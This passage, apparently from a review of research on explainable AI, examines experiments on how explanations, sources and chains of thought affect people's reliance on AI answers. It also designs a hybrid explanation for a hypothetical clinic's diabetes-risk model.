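Experiments with language-model assistants more often measure decisions, because researchers can choose questions with known answers and control when the assistant is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested explanations both without sources, as covered under justifications, and with them. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions. The assistant was right on four and wrong on four. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

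| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. Sources made participants more likely to accept right answers and, unlike explanations, less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

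These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an ordinary assistant's sources may not be. Participants opened them in only about a quarter of the cases where they were available. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. The questions were also unusually hard, and people in a pilot study had answered each of them correctly less than half the time. This difficulty is probably why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no explanation or source.

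An explanation that contradicts the answer can help people catch a mistake. In one case, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. If the assistant wrote explanations without contradictions, readers would lose this clue.

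People are more likely to look at evidence that is already on the page. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw claims that an AI system had judged true or false, such as the claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window, and then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

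Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83 per cent in the group without an explanation, and 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with one. Some people evidently used the explanation as a summary instead of opening all the documents. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to this.

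Because every group had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. The same habit could lead readers to trust an assistant that cites numbers from a bad source. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, earlier research found that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

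### Chains of thought and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested readers who could follow an explanation but generally could not solve the problem themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance examination. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong.

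| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

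"Helpful" here meant helping the reader understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments scored highest, although another model had written them afterwards and they contained no record of how DeepSeek-R1 had worked. They also led people to accept more wrong answers than any other type, so choosing an explanation by its ratings would have meant choosing the worst one for catching mistakes.

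People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this type of explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support so strong a claim. People who saw chains of thought made the same share of correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides, and accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point advantage of both types over no explanation could easily be due to chance.

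Which of the two is better would also depend on how often the model is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, readers of its chain of thought would judge 72 per cent of its answers correctly (0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0), compared with 66 per cent for readers of both sides. With a model that was right only 20 per cent of the time, the figures would be 52 and 56 per cent. The experiment's model was wrong half the time, which made mistakes easy to study but does not represent current models well on school-leavers' problems. Arguments against an answer are most useful where mistakes are common or have serious consequences.

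*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied chains of thought that contained errors and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Those who agreed were less likely to notice flaws in the reasoning. A reader who likes the answer has little reason to look for errors, unlike a developer who is looking for a bug and already suspects that something is wrong.

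### When an explanation improves decisions

Written explanations can improve decisions when the reader can use them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic problems from the American law-school admission test. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong, in one of four forms. With the answer alone, they solved 48.5 per cent of the problems. With the model's written explanation, they solved 72.5 per cent, more than the model's 60 per cent. Explanations written by human experts raised this only to 55.5 per cent, and showing the model's probability for each option did not help.

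The result was different for visual puzzles, in which 100 students had to find the missing picture in a pattern. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6 per cent to more than 50 per cent, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. In a separate experiment, 27 students solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent.

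Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because both are in words. A student can compare each step with the text of a logic problem, but has to translate a description of shapes back into pictures. This is plausible and fits the view that justifications help people who can check them, but the two tasks also used different models and explanations, and each group had only 20 students. Even the most successful group corrected no more than half of the model's mistakes.

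Performing well with an AI's help is also different from learning. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, contrastive explanations taught people the subject but did not help them notice the AI's mistakes.

### Matching types to readers and tasks

In the table, (E) marks an entry that rests on at least one experiment with people, and (A) marks one that rests on argument. An (E) entry has some evidence behind it but is not settled, because many of the experiments were small, used students or simulated systems, or tested models that developers have since replaced. The questions have no mark because they follow from the definitions of the types.

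| Type | Question answered | Suitable reader and task | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | What steps led to this result? | A student reproducing a result (E); a developer or auditor looking for a faulty step (A) | Readers who agree with the answer overlook errors in the steps (E) |
| Provenance | Where did this come from? | Someone checking a factual answer against good sources (E); someone correcting or disputing the data (A) | Citations raise trust even when they give weak support (E) |
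| Justification | Why should I accept this result? | A student solving a verbal logic problem (E); a professional who can check the reasons and look for evidence against them (A) | Readers accept more wrong answers (E) |
| Intuition | What does this model tend to do? | A developer who can test a suspicion at once (A); a new user who will see many results and correct a rough idea (A) | Readers overestimate how well they understand the model (E) |
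| Contrastive explanation | Why this rather than that? | Someone learning a subject or assigning accountability for an accident (E); someone contesting a decision (A) | The system guesses the wrong foil and answers a question the reader did not ask (A) |

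## Why one system may need several types, and how they are combined

A physician, a patient and an auditor may all want an explanation of the same flag from the invented clinic's model. In *Directions*, Chari and colleagues take such differences as a reason to build hybrid explanations, which combine components of several types. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI system has several kinds of reader.
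2. These readers ask different questions about it.
3. No single type of explanation answers all of their questions.

### Testing the argument

Most systems that affect people's lives have several kinds of reader. Chari gives the example of a credit model whose customers and loan officers need different explanations. A program that only its developer uses may have one kind of reader, but even one person can need different explanations at different times, as the clinicians in Toronto did.

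People also ask different questions. *Foundations*, by Chari and colleagues, describes a study of what users wanted to ask the office assistant CALO. Their questions covered the purpose and status of a task, what CALO had done and would do next, and the order and timing of the tasks. But two people may ask the same question and need only different wording. If the physician and patient A both ask which measurements led to the flag, the clinic does not need another type of explanation. It can adapt the same trace, using numbers for the physician and everyday words for the patient.

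No single type of explanation answers every question, which follows largely from the definitions. The clinic's formula comes closest to being an exception, because a statistician can use it to work out any patient's trace, compare patients A and B, and form a general idea of the model. But the formula does not include the name of the laboratory that measured the glucose or a reason to follow up patients who score 2.0.

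The three premises are therefore mostly sound, but they could lead to two different designs. A system could choose the type of explanation that fits each question, or it could merge several types in every answer. The premises mainly support the first design. If the auditor wants to know where the weights came from and patient A wants to know what would have avoided the flag, neither needs the answer to the other's question.

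Merging types of explanation also assumes that one reader needs several of them for one task. In *Directions*, Chari and colleagues write that users need causal justifications to trust a system, statistical evidence to explore further, scientific summaries to understand the system, and everyday explanations that suit their understanding. These are needs of users in general, and a particular user may have only one of them at a time.

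A single user sometimes needs more than one type of explanation. A physician deciding whether to act on a flag from a clinic's program can't know in advance which kind of error to look for. A reasoning trace can reveal a bug in the program, and a source record can reveal a swapped blood sample, so the physician needs both. Combining types also helps when a question is ambiguous, because a system that chooses one type may choose the wrong one.

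### Inference Web and ICEE

Developers built systems that combined types of explanation long before 2020. McGuinness, a co-author of both chapters, worked on two of them, Inference Web (2004) and the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment, or ICEE (2007).

Inference Web explained the answers of web-based programs by combining proofs with sources. A proof, which is a kind of reasoning trace, is the chain of inferences that led to an answer. If the clinic had used Inference Web, the step that turned a glucose of 140 into 1.60 could have linked to the laboratory that reported the 140 and the statistician who fitted the weight of 0.04. A physician who doubted the step could then have checked the arithmetic and its inputs in the same place.

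According to Chari and colleagues, the Inference Web framework had four main parts. IWBase stored information about the sources, IWAbstractor turned long proofs into shorter explanations, IWExplainer let users ask follow-up questions in a dialogue, and IWBrowser displayed the results. Inference Web therefore combined trace and provenance in its records before producing text for the user.

ICEE extended this framework to explain CALO, which had many components that reasoned and learned in different ways. When a user asked about a task, such as why CALO was requesting price quotes, ICEE worked as follows:

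1. A dispatcher identified the type of question and passed it to a suitable explainer.
2. For questions about tasks, this explainer gathered information from the program that ran them. A database kept a record of what each task had done and its current state.
3. A justification generator used this information to write the explanation.

Depending on the type of question, ICEE looked up how a task was defined, what had happened during it, or what would happen next. It mainly worked by choosing an explainer for each question, so its weak point was the dispatcher. A question sent to the wrong explainer would get an answer to something the user had not asked.

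### MetaExplainer

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern system with a similar structure. It uses language models to interpret the question, explainer methods to examine the model being explained, and language models again to write the answer. It supports five types of explanation: case-based, contrastive, counterfactual, data and rationale. The researchers tested it on a well-known set of 768 diabetes records, all from Pima women aged 21 or over.

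In the first stage, called decompose, a language model turns the user's question into a form that a program can process. Suppose someone asks why a 60-year-old woman with a BMI of 28 is more likely to have diabetes. The language model should identify the age and BMI, the high likelihood of diabetes, and the fitting type of explanation, here contrastive. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write training questions and their interpretations, checked them, and used them to train a version of Llama 3.

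The trained model interpreted questions with an F1 score of 59.06 per cent, and mistakes at this stage affect every later step. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's output that was correct, with recall, the share of the correct output that the model produced. The model was also unreliable at identifying the type of explanation. On 53 test questions, its F1 score was 79 per cent for rationale explanations but only 12 per cent for case-based ones. It recognized none of the contrastive questions, though there were only five.

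In the second stage, called delegate, the system looks up the explanation type in the Explanation Ontology to find which explainer methods can produce it. It then runs these methods on the diabetes model, a logistic regression. SHAP supplies feature scores for contrastive explanations, RuleXAI supplies if-then rules for rationale explanations, and Protodash and DiCE supply sample records for the other three types.

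SHAP scored 0.71 for faithfulness, so its feature scores reflected fairly well how much each feature affected the diabetes model's predictions. The rules scored only 0.31 for fidelity, which measures how well they reproduce the model's predictions. SHAP is also a questionable choice for contrastive explanations. MetaExplainer allows these to contain facts, foils or both, so a list of feature scores could qualify without comparing the result with any alternative.

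In the third stage, synthesis, a language model writes two summaries in the form expected for the chosen type, one of the explainer method's output and one of the patient records that match the question. In an evaluation of 170 explanations, the scores were 66 per cent for relevance to the question, 67 per cent for use of the supplied material, and 25 per cent for faithfulness.

Faithfulness at this stage means that the text agrees with the material given to the language model. The abstract reports "70% faithfulness in model explanations", but this is SHAP's score from the delegate stage. Someone who read only the abstract could assume it applied to the finished explanations. Chari and colleagues also describe the finished texts as accurate and close to the explainers' results, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 25 per cent.

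They tested the system with 20 students and researchers who worked with AI, and report that 67 per cent rated it as meeting their overall needs. This figure is less favourable than it sounds because neutral ratings counted as positive, and the 67.41 per cent in the results exactly equals the average of nine separate percentages. Several of these measured curiosity, such as the 93 per cent for wanting to know more about what the AI did. Only 33 per cent gave a neutral or better rating for their confidence in the system, and the same share for using it to make decisions.

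MetaExplainer also chooses between types of explanation more than it merges them, normally picking one for each question. Its results show how much that choice depends on understanding the question, but they provide little evidence about whether readers benefit from several types in one answer.

### Explanations in conversation

A conversation can combine types over several turns, as when a user asks for a trace and then for a counterfactual. Slack and co-authors presented TalkToModel, an influential system of this kind, in 2023. Its language model translated each question into a formal command, which a program then ran. MetaExplainer's developers say TalkToModel offers four types of explanation: contrastive, counterfactual, data and system performance. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports that TalkToModel parsed at most 76.8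 per cent of users' requests correctly.

Barbu and colleagues tested a newer system, the Explainability Assistant, with a model that predicts heart disease. A general-purpose language model reads the user's request and a description of 20 available functions, then selects the functions to run and fills in details such as the patient's number. The program runs them and displays the results in fixed templates without sending them to the language model, which therefore can't misreport them.

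It can still run the wrong function. In a test of six language models on 343 turns of conversation, the share of completely correct responses ranged from 72.0 to 89.8 per cent. When the user had not specified a patient, some models used patient 0 or 1 without any notice. The resulting explanation would be accurate but about the wrong person, and a user who didn't check the patient number might not notice.

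The researchers also compared the assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explainer methods. Ten people with health backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five because of signs of cheating with AI or other misconduct. Using the assistant, four of the remaining five correctly identified the feature that mattered most for a particular patient. Using the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model as a whole, which the dashboard showed beside the patient's own results. However, one participant thought that Gemini, the assistant's language model, was making the heart disease predictions. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined conversation with a dashboard. Such a small study can uncover design problems, but it can't show which interface works better.

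### Experiments with several types

A much larger experiment gives reason for caution. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. Most could also use five explanation methods, which showed feature scores, a feature's general effect, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the effect of changes the participants chose, and the steps of a decision tree.

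| Help with the AI's prediction | Average minutes | Correct decisions | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat with set questions | 52 | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chat that referred to the user's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chat with a language model | 62 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

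All four forms of help led people to agree with the AI more often, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they decided correctly. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have done better than the average participant in any group. The main drawback, shown in the last column, was that people who had been right at first gave up their answer much more often when they had explanations, and most often when a language model presented the explanations.

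The results don't support the abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding of the AI. He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two chats without a language model. The group with the language model was significantly worse than the others at identifying the features that most influenced the AI. This group used GPT-4. A newer language model might explain the features better, but it might also be more persuasive.

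*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear advantage for a chat. In the study, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model, whose graphs showed how each feature affected its predictions. Some participants could ask a chat assistant about the graphs, and others could read a fixed list of questions and answers. On average, participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, and the two groups did equally well. The results are preliminary and the sample was small. Some of the improvement may also have come from common sense, for example when the model predicted more rentals in high winds.

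The order of explanations may matter less than their content. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, showed 20 people three kinds of feature-based explanation, either one after another or all together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with ten people in each, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Everyone saw all three kinds, so the study can't show whether three are better than one.

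To find out whether combining types of explanation helps, researchers would have to compare the combination with each type alone. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers eight studies that used counterfactual explanations, six of which paired them with another type. If people do well with such a pair, it is unclear which type helped them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) recommends integrating several types after finding that feature-based explanations might not improve accuracy. That finding is a reason to try something else, but another single type might work best.

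*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment on factual questions that compared the combination of an explanation and sources with each part alone. Adding the explanation removed much of the benefit of the sources.

### When explainer methods contradict each other

Combining methods is harder when they disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, compared six post hoc methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that they often gave conflicting explanations. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

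Some explanations stop conflicting once it is clear what each one compares. Calling patient A's glucose both the most important factor and irrelevant would seem absurd, but it is the most important factor in comparison with the reference patient and irrelevant in comparison with patient B. A hybrid explanation should therefore keep the two comparisons separate and name the patient that A is compared with in each.

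Other conflicts are real. Suppose one method gives 0.64 as the amount that patient A's BMI of 33 added to the score, relative to a BMI of 25, and another gives 0.10. The clinic can check by changing the BMI to 25 and running the model again. The score falls from 2.54 to 1.90, which confirms the first figure and shows that averaging the two, to get 0.37, would also be wrong. This check is easy when the model uses three independent measurements. In a large network, where the effect of one feature depends on many others, there may be no single correct figure. A system that can't resolve a conflict should show it to the reader, even though this makes the explanation less satisfying.

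### Length and hidden weaknesses

More components also take more time to read. Clinicians in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) had 20 minutes for each consultation and valued a chat interface because it could save time. One said they would consider no longer reviewing the raw data, so a summary meant to help clinicians review the evidence could replace that review.

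An extra component can also reduce trust in the explanation. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), by Bhattacharya and co-workers, tested a dashboard with several visual explanations. Participants liked changing a patient's measurements and watching the predicted risk change. But some didn't understand a chart called Risk Recovery, so they didn't trust it.

The usual solution is to show a short answer first and let readers open the rest, as Inference Web did. This shortens the explanation, but many readers will never open the rest, just as participants in the experiment on factual questions seldom opened the sources. The short answer should therefore include anything a reader must know to make a safe decision.

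Fluent text can also make a weak component look as reliable as a strong one. Suppose a hybrid explanation has four components, each correct 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. All four will be correct in about 66 per cent of cases (0.9⁴), so about one explanation in three will contain at least one error. If a language model has blended the components into a smooth paragraph, the reader can't easily tell which part to doubt.

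MetaExplainer's worked example shows how this can happen. The question concerned a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18, but the data came only from women. The system found no matching records and instead gave averages for a group with a mean age of 68.1. It also presented two rules, which predicted no diabetes for a BMI up to 32.25 and diabetes for a BMI above 37.05. The rules had a fidelity of only 0.4, but the finished text called them "a clear guideline" and omitted both the low score and the lack of men in the data.

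Keeping the components separate makes such weaknesses easier to see. Each component can be labelled with its type and its basis, and a program can insert the results into a fixed template. In Hong and Roth's experiments, a plain template was also more useful than fluent prose for predicting a model's answers. But templates are less flexible. A participant in Barbu and colleagues' study complained that the Explainability Assistant answered a question about the single most important factor with a ranked table.

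### A hybrid explanation for patient A

Several medical systems show different types of explanation together. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023), by Chari, Acharya and co-workers, presents a dashboard for clinicians who treat people with type 2 diabetes. The dashboard shows a patient's predicted risk of kidney disease and the features that contributed to the prediction, and it answers questions with passages from medical guidelines. It thus combines an explanation of the model's prediction with medical reasons that the model may not have used.

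The clinic could do something similar for the physician who sees patient A. Suppose it has the patient records and the judgement about harms that would justify its threshold, and the physician has just seen patient B and wonders why the model treated the two patients differently.

| Text for the physician | Type | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Glucose added 1.60, BMI 0.64 and age 0.30. The total is 2.54, and the threshold is 2.0." | Reasoning trace | The program's execution log |
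| "Patient B has the same glucose but a BMI of 25. With that BMI, patient A would score 1.90 and have no flag." | Contrastive explanation | A second run of the formula with only the BMI changed |
| "The hospital laboratory measured the glucose. A statistician fitted the weights to the records of 2,000 earlier patients." | Provenance | The laboratory's records and the statistician's records |
| "About 1 in 10 earlier patients with scores near 2.0 developed diabetes, and more did at higher scores. We follow up at this level because we consider a missed case nine times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up." | Justification | Patient records for the risk; the clinic's own judgement for the harms |
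| "Glucose usually matters most, then BMI, then age. Do not rely on this for patients over 80." | Intuition | The formula and the measurements of the clinic's usual patients |

The last column matters because these components can fail in different ways. The physician can check the first two by arithmetic, but has to ask the laboratory about a possible sample mix-up. The justification contains a fact about earlier patients and a judgement about harm, and someone could accept the fact but dispute the judgement. Only a prediction test could show whether the last row gives the physician a useful intuition.

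Not every physician needs all five rows. The intuition row is useful to a newcomer but not to someone who has used the model for a year, and the comparison with patient B makes sense only if the physician has that patient in mind. The clinic could test the full table by giving it to some physicians and only the trace to others. The test should include false alarms, a calculation error and a swapped blood sample, and measure how often each group notices that something is wrong.

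Patient A needs a shorter version without technical terms. *Show Me How* (2025) describes a chatbot for patients that combines a score for the risk of cardiovascular disease with charts, suggested questions, and counterfactual advice with reasons. For diabetes risk, *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an interface that shows the predicted figure beside the population average and a description in words, to help users judge what the figure means. The clinic's first message to patient A could be simpler than either:

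| Text for patient A | Type | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Our program suggested a follow-up mainly because your blood glucose was high. Your weight and age also added to your score." | Reasoning trace in everyday words | The program's execution log |
| "More than 1 in 10 earlier patients with scores like yours developed diabetes, so we would like to examine you." | Justification | The clinic's patient records |
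| "The hospital laboratory measured your glucose. Please tell us if you ate shortly before the test." | Provenance | The laboratory's records |

This message leaves out the counterfactual that a glucose below 126.5 would have avoided the flag. The counterfactual describes only how the formula works, but in a first message Patient A could mistake it for a treatment target. Patient A can have it on request.

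Separate components are also easier to correct. If the laboratory finds that patient A's glucose was 120, the score falls to 1.74 and the flag disappears. The program must then replace the trace, the comparison with patient B and the record of the measurement. The reasons for the threshold stay the same, and the clinic can use them to explain to patient A why a follow-up is no longer necessary.
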